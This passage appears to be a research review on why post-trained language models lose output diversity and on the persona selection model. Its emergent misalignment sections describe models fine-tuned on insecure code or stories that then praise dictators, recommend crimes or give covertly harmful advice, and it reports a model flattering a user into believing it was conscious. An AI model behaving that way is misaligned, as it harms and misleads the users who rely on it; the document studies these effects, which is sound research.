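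The Instruct lineage provides even stronger evidence. Its developers started it from the Think model after SFT, and its own SFT stage then restored a median of 40% of the lost diversity, which shows that SFT does not always narrow a model. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, embedding distance rose from 0.12 to 0.33, close to the base model's 0.35. But the recovery was small where variety arguably matters most: about 12% of the loss on WritingPrompts, a collection of story prompts, and 13% on PRISM, which includes contested questions. On the IFEval and WildBench benchmarks, the broader data reduced variety further.

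Both lineages also ended up about equally narrow. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that data composition affects when and how sharply a model narrows but not the level it finally reaches, and that raising this level probably requires a different algorithm. This conclusion strongly supports the objective-based view, but it may go too far. The lineages share an SFT ancestor and a pool of DPO prompts, so their similar final levels could also come from similar data.

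The RL-Zero models maximised reward without a KL penalty and kept 93% of the base model's diversity. This is only weak evidence against the objective-based view, because training had probably not moved the models far enough to show where reward maximisation would eventually lead. They also kept most of the base model's weaknesses. On the first attempt, they solved between 50% and 61% of GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, compared with 56% for the base model, 80% for Instruct and 93% for Think. The kind of reward may also have affected diversity. The model rewarded for following instructions kept 99% of the base model's diversity, while one of the two code-trained models kept 88% and the other kept more.

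All of this evidence comes from one model family at one size. The two SFT datasets differ in content and format as well as in the number of sources, and no run tests Instruct's broader data on an untouched base model. The low sampling temperature may matter too. Sampling at 0.6 instead of the recommended 1.0 cut the base model's embedding distance by 11% on average. That is far less than Think's 62% loss, but the researchers ran this check only on the base model, so we don't know how large the gap would be at 1.0.

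### Similar meanings in varied words

Sixteen answers from a tuned model can be worded differently and still have much the same meaning. Averaged over the tasks, embedding distance fell from 0.32 in the base model to 0.12 in Think and 0.11 in Instruct, and the effective number of modes fell from about 3.4 to 1.8. Karouzos and colleagues also measured variety of wording by counting distinct word sequences and correcting for length. On average, this variety held steady or rose. For Think's stories, it rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Repeated phrases in a base model's output also lower its wording score, so part of this rise may only mean that the tuned model repeats itself less.

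The researchers also used a classifier to judge whether pairs of answers contradicted each other. On PRISM, Think lost 78% of its embedding distance, but its answers still contradicted one another slightly more than they agreed, while Instruct's answers tended to agree. It isn't clear whether Think was giving a range of positions or was inconsistent.

The researchers conclude that Think's narrowness is in the model's weights and that turning off reasoning does not bring diversity back. Reasoning before answering might have caused the narrowness by leading every attempt to the same conclusion, so they inserted an empty reasoning block to make Think answer directly. On GSM8K, accuracy fell from 93% to 75%, but embedding distance stayed at 0.05.

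This holds for most tasks, but their own figures show clear exceptions in summarisation. On TL;DR, a set of Reddit posts, embedding distance doubled from 0.16 to 0.32, close to the base model's 0.35. It also roughly doubled on two sets of news articles. But the summaries got worse. On TL;DR, the share that an AI judge preferred to a reference summary fell from 38% to 13%. Some of the recovered variety therefore probably came from bad summaries.

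### Losing wrong answers and losing right ones

A model that stops making mistakes will usually look less diverse, because there are many ways to be wrong. Karouzos and colleagues tried to separate this effect from a real loss of variety by comparing the embedding distance among all answers with the distance among correct answers only, on six tasks with checkable answers. If the distance among correct answers also falls, the model's correct answers have become less varied.

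They estimate that this kind of narrowing accounts for 83% of the loss on IFEval, which tests whether a model obeys instructions such as word limits. It accounts for 57% to 64% in maths, 38% on a set of Python exercises called MBPP, and less than 10% on HumanEval, another programming test. The MBPP figure is doubtful because the averages in their tables imply more than 60%. The average structural difference between two correct MBPP programs also falls markedly, from 0.93 in the base model to 0.59 in Think.

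The narrowing makes majority voting less useful. Developers often sample many answers and take the most common one, which helps only if the attempts differ. On GSM8K, this raised the base model's accuracy from 56% to 80%, but Think's by only 0.4 percentage points. Think had little room to improve, so a fairer comparison uses two models that were each right about 49% of the time on algebra problems. Majority voting added 15 points for an RL-Zero model and 7 for Think with its reasoning turned off. The RL-Zero model's correct answers were about twice as diverse as Think's.

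Stories have no correct answer, so for creative writing the researchers compared diversity with quality. The base model's 16 stories per prompt contained 6.9 effective modes, while those of the final Think and Instruct models contained 2.6. Measured by embedding distance, both had lost about 63% of the base model's diversity. GPT-4.1-mini, used as the judge, still rated their stories better than the base model's more than 97% of the time. The RL-Zero models kept nearly all the diversity but won only about half of their comparisons.

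A judge who compares two stories at a time can't notice that the winners resemble one another. The win rate therefore shows that the typical story improved, but not whether the improvement required a loss of variety. Studies that examine stories and style more closely provide evidence on that question.

### A preference for familiar text

The Olmo comparison mostly concerns example responses, whereas Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) look at preference pairs in *Verbalized Sampling*. They argue that people prefer text that feels familiar, which they call typicality bias. Psychologists have long found that people tend to like what they have met before and to judge text more truthful when it is easy to process. If labellers share these tendencies, they will tend to choose the more conventional of two equally good jokes, and the reward model will learn to score conventional jokes higher.

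To express this mathematically, Zhang and colleagues use the base model's probability for a response as a measure of how typical it is:

r(y) = r_true(y) + α log π_ref(y) + noise

Here r_true is how good the response actually is, and α is the strength of the bias. When α is zero, equally good responses earn equal rewards. When it is positive, the reward slopes towards whatever the base model already writes most. With this reward, the reweighting formula for the optimum under a KL penalty becomes

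π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^γ × exp(r_true(y) / β), where γ = 1 + α/β

The exponent γ sharpens the base model's preferences. In the earlier invented example, the base model wrote rhymed verse 45% of the time and free verse 30%, a ratio of 1.5. If we treat each form as a single response and assume that the two are equally good and α is 0.1, the ratio becomes 2.3 at β = 0.1 and 87 at β = 0.01. Without the bias, it would stay at 1.5 for any β.

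Real modes contain many responses, and the exponent also penalises variety within a mode. Suppose two kinds of joke each make up half of the base model's output, but one kind is spread over 10 equally likely jokes and the other over 100. With γ at 2, the first kind becomes ten times as common as the second, because each of its jokes was ten times as probable in the base model. The bias therefore favours stock material over varied material even when the base model produces both equally often.

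Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated responses separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with the same correctness rating, they found that the more probable response tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. They estimated α at 0.57 ± 0.07 using probabilities from Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 ± 0.07 using probabilities from GLM 4.5.

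This is good evidence of a correlation, but two equally correct answers can differ in clarity, completeness or tone. If base models give higher probability to clear writing, part of the measured α reflects real quality. The estimates are also hard to use for predictions, because Zhang and colleagues computed log-probabilities per token, whereas the formula uses the probability of the whole response. It would therefore be wrong to put 0.57 straight into γ.

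Their own results also limit how much the bias can explain. They measured the diversity of poems from Tulu 3, a 70-billion-parameter model whose developers released a checkpoint from each training stage. Diversity, on a scale with a maximum of 100%, fell from 45.4% in the base model to 20.8% after SFT and 10.8% after DPO, so about 70% of the loss came before the model was trained on any preference pairs. Typicality bias could still have contributed during SFT if the people or models that produced the examples also favoured conventional text, but the HelpSteer test doesn't cover that.

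### Asking for several answers at once

Zhang and colleagues propose a remedy called verbalized sampling, which needs no training. The user asks for, say, five jokes about coffee with their probabilities instead of a single joke. Zhang and colleagues reason that a tuned model gives the most typical response to any request, and that the most typical response to a request for a distribution is a varied list. They asked Claude 4 Sonnet to name US states with probabilities. Averaged over ten trials, the probabilities came close to the states' frequencies in a large pretraining corpus, while direct requests mostly produced a few states such as California and Texas.

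In creative writing, the method gave 1.6 to 2.1 times the diversity of direct prompting. In poems by the Tulu model after DPO, it retained about 67% of the base model's diversity, compared with 24% for direct prompting. Larger models gained more than smaller ones. Human raters scored pairs of outputs from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar), and their average for jokes rose from 1.83 to 3.01.

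Most of that last gain may come from asking for several jokes at once. A plain request for a list, with no mention of probabilities, scored 2.93. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) reports that verbalized sampling does about as well as, or worse than, asking for all the answers. On simple questions with many valid answers, GPT-4o covered 93% of the answers within 100 attempts when given the plain request, 87% when the request also asked for probabilities, and 78% with the original verbalized-sampling prompt. For a small Llama model, adding probabilities to the plain request helped slightly. In the creative-writing tests by Zhang and colleagues, their method beat plain lists, so the benefit of asking for probabilities seems to depend on the task.

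Either way, a change of prompt recovered much of the missing variety. This counts against the claim by Karouzos and colleagues that diversity collapse can't be addressed at inference time alone, without further training. They tested only one change at inference, turning off reasoning. The success of verbalized sampling is weak evidence for typicality bias, because the same prompt might recover variety that some other cause had suppressed.

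### Fine-tuning that adds variety

If data determine variety, fine-tuning on varied responses should make a model's responses more varied when they are too narrow. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) test this in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*. They measure the probability that two independent responses to the same prompt are identical, or their average similarity, and divide the model's figure by the figure for the people it should imitate. A ratio of 2 means the model offers half as many effective choices as those people, and a ratio below 1 means its responses are too varied.

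The researchers fine-tuned four small instruction-tuned models on answers to three large social surveys. Three of the four began with median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. With enough examples, all four came close to 1, the human level, on every survey. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on human solutions to programming problems. The ratios started between 0.74 and 1.64, and fine-tuning moved them towards 1 from both directions.

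Their mathematics explains how SFT can err either way. For a single next token, the expected ratio is

1 + (variance + squared bias + alignment) / C

where C is the chance that two tokens drawn from the target distribution match. Variance is how much the fitted probabilities change from one training run to another, and it always makes the model look too narrow. If the right split is 50–50 but half of all runs give 60–40 and the other half 40–60, the average is correct, yet two draws from any one run match 52% of the time instead of 50%. The alignment term depends on where the model starts and can be negative. A model that starts at 50–50 when the right split is 90–10 is too varied until it has learned more.

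Skobelev and colleagues also prove that the gap between the two matching probabilities is at most the square root of the KL divergence from the target to the model. SFT reduces this divergence, so given enough data and a good fit, the model's diversity must approach that of the target. Since a matching probability lies between 0 and 1, the bound is informative only when the divergence is below 1, which is hard to achieve for long responses.

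These results show that SFT does not inherently reduce variety. They don't show that ordinary post-training would preserve it, because one or two models often write an assistant's examples, and those examples vary far less than the answers of thousands of survey respondents. Skobelev and colleagues also accept that collecting more preference pairs does not remove narrowing caused by a preference objective.

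### What was missing before post-training

Comparisons with the base model assume that it has the full variety of human text. Wu and Farnia (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?*, find that it has somewhat less. They took short passages from the training text of three open model families, OLMo, Pythia and GPT-Neo, and had each model continue the openings of these passages. They then computed an effective number of distinct continuations, controlling for variety in the openings.

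When OLMo sampled from its unaltered probabilities, its text scored 297 and the original text scored 339, a shortfall of 12%. The shortfall was about 8% for the other two models. Always choosing the most likely token made the shortfall much larger, while giving models more context reduced it. With openings of 32 tokens and continuations of 64, OLMo's shortfall was under 4%. Post-training therefore starts from a model that has already lost some variety, though apparently not very much.

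*Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) makes the more optimistic claim that base models capture the diversity of human speakers. Part of its evidence is that base models wrote more varied continuations of Reddit conversations than their tuned counterparts did, on all three measures. Both findings can be true, since a base model can be more varied than its tuned version but less varied than the text it learned from.

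Fortier, Chen and West (2026) challenge this view more directly in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, arguing that SFT data mostly reveal habits the base model already has. They fine-tuned the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on about 950 general examples plus 30 metaphors, none about the topics they would test. The tuned model still favoured particular comparisons for most topics, such as time as a river.

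Next they added a single metaphor about each topic to the training data. The added comparison appeared in 48% to 92% of outputs when it was the one the model already favoured, but in only 1% to 12% when it was the model's sixth favourite. Comparing time to a sandwich or nostalgia to a cupcake had no visible effect, and the model still compared time to a river in 48% of outputs.

Base models could produce similar habits without any fine-tuning. When given a plain opening, they completed metaphors about time in many ways. When the researchers put "Sure! Happy to help." before the opening, Llama compared time to a river in 87% of outputs, and the Olmo 3 base model compared it to a thief in 85%.

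Fortier and colleagues conclude that SFT data can amplify convergence but not introduce it. This is too strong, because in their own results the sandwich metaphor took hold after five to seven copies. They also tested only one task and five topics, with a fine-tuning set far smaller than those used for commercial assistants. Still, their experiments weaken the idea that a model copies the proportions in its SFT data. At least with small datasets, the examples seem to work partly by selecting among the model's existing habits.

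### Where this view conflicts with the objective-based one

The two views hardly conflict on typicality bias. Labellers favour typical text, so the reward does too, and the objective then sharpens the output distribution by an amount that depends on α/β. Better labels would lower α and a stronger penalty would raise β, and either change would preserve variety. Zhang and colleagues call the bias more fundamental than algorithmic causes because it would remain even with a perfect reward model, but with a large enough β it would barely change the output.

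The conflict over SFT remains even if GX-Chen and colleagues are right about the reinforcement-learning objective, because that objective can't explain losses that occur before any reward or penalty applies. Those losses made up most of the total in both Think and the Tulu poems.

The training data can't explain every loss either. On the HypoSpace puzzles, models trained on the same data found far more of the valid answers once the rewards were rescaled. In the experiment that rewarded a small model equally for 1 and 2, nearly every ordinary run settled on one number. No example responses or human preferences favoured either number, and the only bias came from the base model.

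## The view that fine-tuning selects a character and leaves the others in place

In the metaphor experiment by Fortier and colleagues, the words "Sure! Happy to help." made an untuned base model far more predictable, probably because the model had already learned from its pretraining text how helpful people talk. Post-training may work in much the same way, making one kind of speaker the default without erasing the others.

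Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) state this view in detail in *The Persona Selection Model*. They work at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and credit the idea to earlier writers.

### Characters as hypotheses

Marks and colleagues compare a base model to an author because, to continue a story well, it has to keep track of what each character knows and wants. If Linda asks a colleague for a reference, for example, the model has to keep track of the fact that he wants the same job and that she doesn't know this. The model's personas include real people, fictional people and the AI systems of science fiction.

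A developer can turn a base model into a crude chatbot by laying out text as a dialogue between a user and an "Assistant" and letting the model write the Assistant's lines. The Assistant is then one more character, and Marks and colleagues claim that this remains true after post-training. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a short summary for the public, describes post-training as "refining and fleshing out" the Assistant without fundamentally changing its nature.

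In the formal version of *the persona selection model*, pretraining produces a probability distribution over personas, which includes many possible versions of the Assistant. Each training example then counts as evidence about which version is the right one:

P(persona | examples) ∝ P(persona) × P(response 1 | prompt 1, persona) × P(response 2 | prompt 2, persona) × …

In a hypothetical example, a model starts with three versions of the Assistant, and a developer trains it on programming answers that contain a security flaw nobody asked for.

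| Version of the Assistant | Share before training | Chance of adding such a flaw | Share after one example | Share after two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conscientious | 98% | 0.1% | 43% | 0.5% |
| Careless | 1.5% | 2% | 13% | 3% |
| Malicious | 0.5% | 20% | 44% | 97% |

If the user had asked for flawed code, perhaps for a class on security, all three versions would write it about equally often, so training on the example would not change their shares.

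Korbak and colleagues also treat fine-tuning as a Bayesian update, but one that changes the weights of responses rather than characters. On the selection view, training on one kind of prompt can change the answers to quite different prompts, because a person who does one thing is more likely to do certain others. This prediction best distinguishes the selection view from the other two.

The view also predicts the senses in which a mode will survive. A tuned model might stop writing free verse by default because free verse doesn't suit the Assistant character. It should still represent free verse internally and write it when a prompt calls for a different poet.

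Marks and colleagues limit the claim. They accept that models learn new skills in post-training, such as the syntax for using software tools. They think training leaves a distribution over versions of the Assistant rather than one consistent character, and that this distribution keeps shifting with the conversation. They also expect the model to play the character imperfectly.

### Narrow training with broad effects

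The best-known evidence comes from emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that fine-tuning a chat model on 6,000 examples of insecure code led it to praise dictators and recommend crimes in conversations unrelated to code. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that 20% of the answers to eight selected questions were misaligned, as were 6% of the answers to a broader set of 48. When Betley and colleagues presented the same code as material for a security course, most of the effect disappeared.

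Marks and colleagues explain this, as in the table above, by treating unrequested flaws, but not requested ones, as evidence of a malicious, subversive or sarcastic speaker. Developers now apply this as a remedy by rewriting training prompts so that the user asks for the bad behaviour, a method called inoculation prompting.

The same reasoning can explain some stranger results. A model trained to use archaic names for birds began to answer other questions as if it were the nineteenth century, and claimed that the United States had 38 states. Another model was trained on many paraphrases of the statement that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, it wrote in German, though its training data contained no examples of Pangolin doing so.

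Such an explanation is easy to fit after the fact. Most people who write insecure code are careless, so a null result could also have seemed to support the theory. In the table, the malicious version comes out ahead only because of the invented 20%. If the figure for the careless version were higher, the theory would predict a sloppy model instead of a cruel one. The bird names are better evidence because it is hard to think of another group of people who use them.

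A literal Bayesian update would also change a model's behaviour much more than fine-tuning does in practice. In the table, two examples are enough to make the malicious version almost certain, yet thousands of real examples produced misaligned answers only 6% to 20% of the time. The difference is large even allowing for a malicious character giving some harmless answers. Marks and colleagues themselves think the evidence is somewhat too weak to strictly equate fine-tuning with conditioning.

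A rival explanation, which Nadaf calls accumulation, is that each training step changes the network in directions that help with the narrow task, and some of those directions also happen to affect other behaviour. This process does not require the model to represent a type of speaker beforehand.

Nadaf looked for such a representation in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a chat model. He had it read identical responses after a prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and after one describing the same speaker as cautious. Since the responses were the same, the difference in activations reflected the prompt's description of the speaker. For each of four subject areas, he summarised the differences with four directions in the model's 5,120-dimensional activation space. The directions from different areas overlapped by 51%, compared with less than 0.1% for random ones.

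Nadaf then removed these persona directions from the model's activations throughout a narrow fine-tuning run, and broad misalignment fell from 27.7% of answers to none. Removing random directions had no effect. Adding the persona directions to the original model, without fine-tuning, produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. A fixed amount of bad training data also had more effect when he spread it over four subjects. The selection view predicts this, because a speaker who gives bad advice on several subjects is probably not just ignorant of one of them, such as medicine.

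These experiments support the selection view, but they leave important gaps. Removing the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour, so it may just have kept the model from learning from the fine-tuning data. Nadaf extracted the directions from a model that had already been through post-training, so the experiments don't show whether they came from pretraining. The original contrast also didn't reappear in this model's written answers. Training on insecure code made 1.8% to 5.2% of them misaligned, and training on the educational version made 4.5% to 8.0% misaligned.

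Other results fit the idea of a single hidden misaligned character less well. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned a larger Qwen model on six kinds of harmful data. Some of the resulting models gave harmful answers and described themselves as misaligned, while others gave harmful answers but described themselves as aligned. The second pattern could come from a hypocritical character, but the theory predicts less if researchers can add such a character whenever the results require one. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) cites work by Soligo and colleagues, who argue that models learn the broad behaviour because it is easier for the optimiser to find than the narrow one. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) concludes that the cause is still unsettled, because researchers have tested each explanation on different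 models and data.

### Characters that change together

*Story Imprinting* (2026) tests the idea that the Assistant is related to ordinary human characters. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories in which one person helps another. In 100 of them, the helper is insulted and begins to give subtly harmful advice. The tuned model gave harmful advice in 16% of test conversations in which the user became rude, and never when the user stayed polite. A model tuned only on stories without harmful advice gave such advice in 0.9% of conversations with rude users.

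The stories contained no AI characters, so the researchers suggest that the result may conflict with the persona selection model. The conflict seems mild, because Marks and colleagues expect the Assistant to draw on human characters. A further experiment supports that expectation. The researchers gave helpful characters one odd habit, such as talking about bees, and dismissive characters another, such as talking about crows. The Assistant mostly picked up the helpful characters' habit. When a system prompt made the model play a dismissive persona, it picked up the dismissive characters' habit more often.

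The result makes "leaves the others in place" look too simple. If a few thousand stories can give a new habit to every helpful character, or to every dismissive one, then the model does not store its characters separately, and training aimed at one will also change similar ones.

### Features that base and tuned models share

If post-training selects among existing characters, a base model and its tuned version should represent characters in much the same way. Researchers often check this with sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activations into "features", each active for a particular kind of content. Marks and colleagues report that autoencoders trained on a base model usually work well on the tuned version. They also describe work in which Wang and colleagues found a "toxic persona" feature in GPT-4o that became more active after training on harmful data. The same feature responds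 to quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining documents. Strengthening or weakening it made misaligned answers more or less common.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found a similar pattern in four open models. Harmful fine-tuning strengthened features for sarcasm, deception and manipulation and weakened those for the assistant identity. Fine-tuning on human-written documents did not reliably make models misaligned, but fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs generated from them did. The pairs may cause more misalignment because they present the bad behaviour as the Assistant's own.

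Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence on timing in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*. They used saved checkpoints of the Olmo 3 base model to study four traits: evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous. For each trait, they prompted the model to write about a character who had it and one who didn't, averaged the activations in each case, and subtracted the second average from the first. The result is a persona vector. Adding it to the activations while a model writes should strengthen the trait.

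Usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining, although humour had barely emerged by the end. Vectors from early in pretraining could still bring out the traits in the model after SFT, DPO and RLVR. The researchers conclude that post-training "only tunes [the persona's] volume".

Steering was less effective on some of the later models, and most of the drop came at DPO. SFT weakened steering only towards impoliteness, while evil and sycophancy became harder to bring out once the preference pairs used in DPO penalised harmful content. Karouzos and colleagues found that the same Instruct lineage lost more variety at SFT than at DPO, so the stage that narrows ordinary answers most need not be the one that suppresses a particular character.

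This is stronger evidence than a probe gives, because the vector changes what the model writes. It still does not show that a user could bring out the trait with a prompt. Four broad traits are also a small sample of what a base model can imitate. A general sense of humour could survive fine-tuning even if many specific comic voices were lost.

*Whether, Not Which* (2026) found that probes for emotion work equally well on base models and their tuned versions, although tuning rearranges the representations. Tuned models do have some new features, but Marks and colleagues cite an analysis in which under 1% of features were specific to the tuned model, mostly for things like refusing requests and handling false information. Such counts are difficult to make because a common comparison method can label a feature as new when the base model represents the same concept by a different combination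 of features (*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, 2025).

A low count should not be too reassuring either, because a single refusal feature can affect many answers. Marks and colleagues also caution that features inherited from pretraining may be easier to interpret than new ones, in which case current tools would mostly detect evidence that favours their theory.

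### What the Assistant may leave unexplained

Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a chat model's behaviour the Assistant persona can explain. On the "operating system" view, at one extreme, the network only runs a simulation, and every goal belongs to a character in it. On the "shoggoth" view, at the other extreme, the network has its own goals and uses the Assistant as a mask. In an intermediate case, post-training might build a simple mechanism that switches between personas, for example to whichever one keeps the user talking. The model would then pursue engagement even if no persona had that aim.

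Outside the chat format, tuned models often behave like base models. Given only the words "Please write me a poem about cats", Claude Opus 4.6 continued them as if they were part of a data file. This suggests that much of the base model's range survives fine-tuning. It also counts against the "shoggoth" view, in which the Assistant masks hidden goals, because no such goals appeared when the Assistant was absent.

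Another experiment shows that training on the Assistant's lines can affect other text. The researchers wrote a user's message saying that a coin flip would decide between two tasks, a probability exercise that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tends to prefer and a plainly harmful request. They stopped the message just before the result and let the model continue it. The model wrote the result that selected the exercise 88% of the time and the result that selected the harmful request 1% of the time. Across many versions of this test, the base model gave each result a probability of about 50%. Since the model was continuing the user's message, post-training had also changed how it writes people other than the Assistant. Marks and colleagues suggest that the Assistant's traits may leak into other personas, which would mean that those personas survive in an altered form.

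Marks and colleagues also doubt that the account will stay as accurate as it is now. Some experiments suggest that post-training mostly brings out existing abilities, but small models fine-tuned on hard chess puzzles seem to have learned new ones. Models may come to resemble pretraining characters less as developers spend more on post-training. Marks and colleagues saw no clear sign of this during 2025, when such spending grew substantially, but they relied on their impressions and did not measure it.

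### The Assistant Axis

Moskvoretskii and colleagues studied four traits, whereas Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, tried to map characters in general. They listed 275 roles, from editor and gamer to ghost and oracle, and worked with three chat models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

For each role they combined five system prompts with 240 questions, which gave 1,200 responses. Different characters would answer these questions differently, such as how they view people who take credit for others' work. An AI judge sorted the responses by whether the model played the role fully, partly or not at all, and the researchers dropped the last group. They then averaged the activations in a middle layer over all the words of the remaining responses to get role vectors. Full and partial performances got separate vectors, so each model ended up with between 377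 and 463 of them.

Principal component analysis finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. Between 4 and 19 directions accounted for 70% of the variation between roles, depending on the model. The main direction was very similar in all three models, with correlations above 0.92. Roles such as bard, ghost and trickster lay towards one end, and evaluator, analyst and consultant towards the other.

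The researchers also recorded the models answering the same questions without a role. On a scale from 0 to 1, where the ends are the most extreme roles, this default Assistant lay 0.03 from the end of the main direction and at least 0.27 from either end of each of the next nine. The Assistant is thus extreme along the main direction but fairly average along the others. Lu and colleagues define the Assistant Axis as the average activation of the default Assistant minus the average over all fully played roles, which gives nearly the same direction as the main one.

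To see whether this structure came from pretraining, they ran the base version of Gemma on the tuned version's responses and repeated the analysis. The main directions were nearly identical in the two versions. This shows that the base model represents the same differences between characters, but not that it would write as those characters itself.

A steering experiment partly fills that gap. The researchers steered two base models along the axis while the models completed openings such as "My job is to". Steering towards the Assistant end produced more completions about therapists and consultants and fewer about people with a religious purpose. The axis therefore seems to have started as a direction for helpful professionals and become linked with being an AI later.

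The other characters were still easy to elicit from the tuned models. When the researchers told Qwen that it was a debugger and asked its name, it replied that it was Qwen, a language model. After they steered it slightly away from the Assistant, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over ten years of experience. Stronger steering often produced a mystical or theatrical style.

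Some conversations have a similar effect without any steering. Lu and colleagues had other AI models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each of four subjects. All three models being tested stayed near the Assistant end when they helped with code or writing, but moved well away from it when users talked through emotional problems or pressed them about AI consciousness. The researchers call this movement persona drift.

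The position of a response depended mostly on the message just before it, rather than on the slow slide implied by the name. The content of that message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in position, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its last response. Practical questions tended to return the model to the Assistant character. Length still matters, because users' messages escalate as a conversation goes on.

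In one conversation, a user grew convinced that Qwen was conscious, and the model eventually called them "a pioneer of the new kind of mind". When the researchers replayed the same messages while preventing the activations from moving too far from the Assistant end, the responses became more measured. This suggests that the movement along the axis helped cause the behaviour.

Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training only "loosely tethers" models to the Assistant character. Their results are good evidence that other characters survive, some of which may be harmful. However, they tested three open models without reasoning training and used simulated users. The directions that separate roles also account for only 19% to 34% of the variation in activations during ordinary chats.

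Lu and colleagues also describe the Assistant as a mixture of many character types, which suggests that "selects" is not quite the right word. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) likewise describes an assistant built from fragments of many speakers, and warns that it may inherit values that developers never intended.

### Advice that nearly always reassures

A persona can also be smaller than an identity, such as the stance a friend takes when asked for advice. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (Kumar, Vold and colleagues, 2026) sorts advice into five such stances. A Healer comforts, a Stoic challenges and a Technician gives neutral, practical help. An Enabler comforts people in a way that bypasses their judgement, and a Doomer is harsh and offers no way forward.

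One study compared popular human replies to 1,280 situations from Reddit with replies from GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. An AI judge classed 91.3% to 99.8% of the models' replies as the Healer persona, compared with 46.2% of the human replies. The effective number of personas, which could range from 1 to 5, was 3.87 for humans and between 1.01 and 1.45 for the models.

Across the Olmo 3 checkpoints, most of the increase in Healer replies came from supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on example responses, before any preference training. On a larger set of situations, the share of Healer replies was 26.9% for the base model, 70.2% after SFT, 78.2% after DPO and 74.0% in the finished Instruct model. All three AI judges found that reassurance increased, but only one found that the overall variety of stances declined.

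Kumar and colleagues first tried to restore variety by training the Instruct model to imitate the human replies. Variety returned to the human level, but the models became unpleasant. In situations where the human had replied as a Stoic, 57% to 68% of the models' replies were Doomer. The researchers asked 178 people with experience of giving advice to rank the replies without knowing where they came from. The raters ranked each imitation model's replies above the original model's only about a quarter of the time, both for what the person would want now and for what would help in the longer term.

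One possible explanation, on the selection view, is that a blunt reply from Reddit is evidence both that the Assistant challenges people and that it is the sort of character who enjoys doing so. A simpler explanation is that a 7-billion-parameter model can copy a harsh tone more easily than good judgement.

The original model rarely challenged people constructively. In situations that called for it, at least one of six attempts succeeded only 7.9% of the time. Guidance based on the human reply raised this to between 21.7% and 23.1%, but most of the missing behaviour still did not return, at least with these prompts.

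Kumar and colleagues then trained a probe on the model's activations at the end of the prompt, before it had written anything, to predict whether the situation called for comfort, challenge or practical help. Human replies served as the standard. The probe was right 65.4% of the time, averaged over the three kinds, compared with 33% for guessing. The model's replies matched the standard 30.8% of the time. The probe identified 75% of the cases that called for challenge, but the model challenged people in only 5% of them.

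The probe's success does not show that the model identifies when to challenge people and then suppresses the challenge. The probe had an advantage because it was trained on the human choices and the Instruct model was not. A probe that used only the model's initial encoding of the words, before any further processing, reached 59.9%. Much of the information is therefore in the wording of the situation, and the model may not use it.

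The researchers compared 13 training recipes. The best began by separating the stance of the human reply from its wording. For each situation, the Instruct model wrote three ordinary replies and three more with guidance drawn from the human reply. The researchers used whichever of the six was closest in stance to the human reply for SFT. They then applied GRPO with a reward for the quality of the advice, which did not depend on the human reply.

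After the first step, 32.6% of replies matched the human stance, and after the second, 40.7% did. Constructive challenge rose from 39.5% to 51.0% in situations that warranted it. On the three-way test, the final model's replies reached 44.9%, while the probe's accuracy hardly changed, at 62.3%. These results fit the view that fine-tuning selects a character, because the model's behaviour changed while the information inside it stayed roughly the same.

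In a second study, 159 raters ranked this model above the original 56.3% of the time for longer-term help and 49.5% of the time for immediate appeal. They also rated its advice slightly more harmful, by 0.21 points on a seven-point scale, though the AI judges had predicted less harm. Neither study followed people who took the advice.

### When the ability to play characters degrades

This view assumes that fine-tuning leaves the model's ability to play characters intact. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) argue that harmful fine-tuning damages this ability, making characters cruder and harder to tell apart. They call this damage persona-model collapse.

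Researchers fine-tuned four chat models, including GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, on the insecure code from the original experiment, and trained matching versions on secure code. Each model then played 100 characters, such as a tour guide specialising in Himalayan plants. In each role, it answered 30 questions about morality ten times each, on a scale from 0 to 5.

After training on insecure code, the characters gave more extreme answers. GPT-4o chose 0 or 5 for 19% of its answers before fine-tuning and 73% afterwards. The characters also became less consistent. Robustness, defined as 1 divided by the typical spread of repeated answers to the same question in the same role, fell by 75% on average, which corresponds to a spread about four times as large. General ability seemed unharmed, since none of the models did detectably worse on a broad test of knowledge.

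Costa and Vicente gave one of the models, Qwen3-235B, 1,000 character descriptions and measured the effective number of independent directions along which the resulting activations varied. In the final layer, this number was 10.5% lower after training on insecure code. If training had only moved every character the same distance towards malice, the number would not have changed.

Marks and colleagues published before this study, but their account supports a reasonable reply to it. They expect a distribution over versions of the Assistant rather than one stable personality, and they never claimed that models play characters perfectly. A model that switches between a kind version and a cruel one would give extreme and inconsistent answers. Costa and Vicente themselves say that selection and collapse can happen together.

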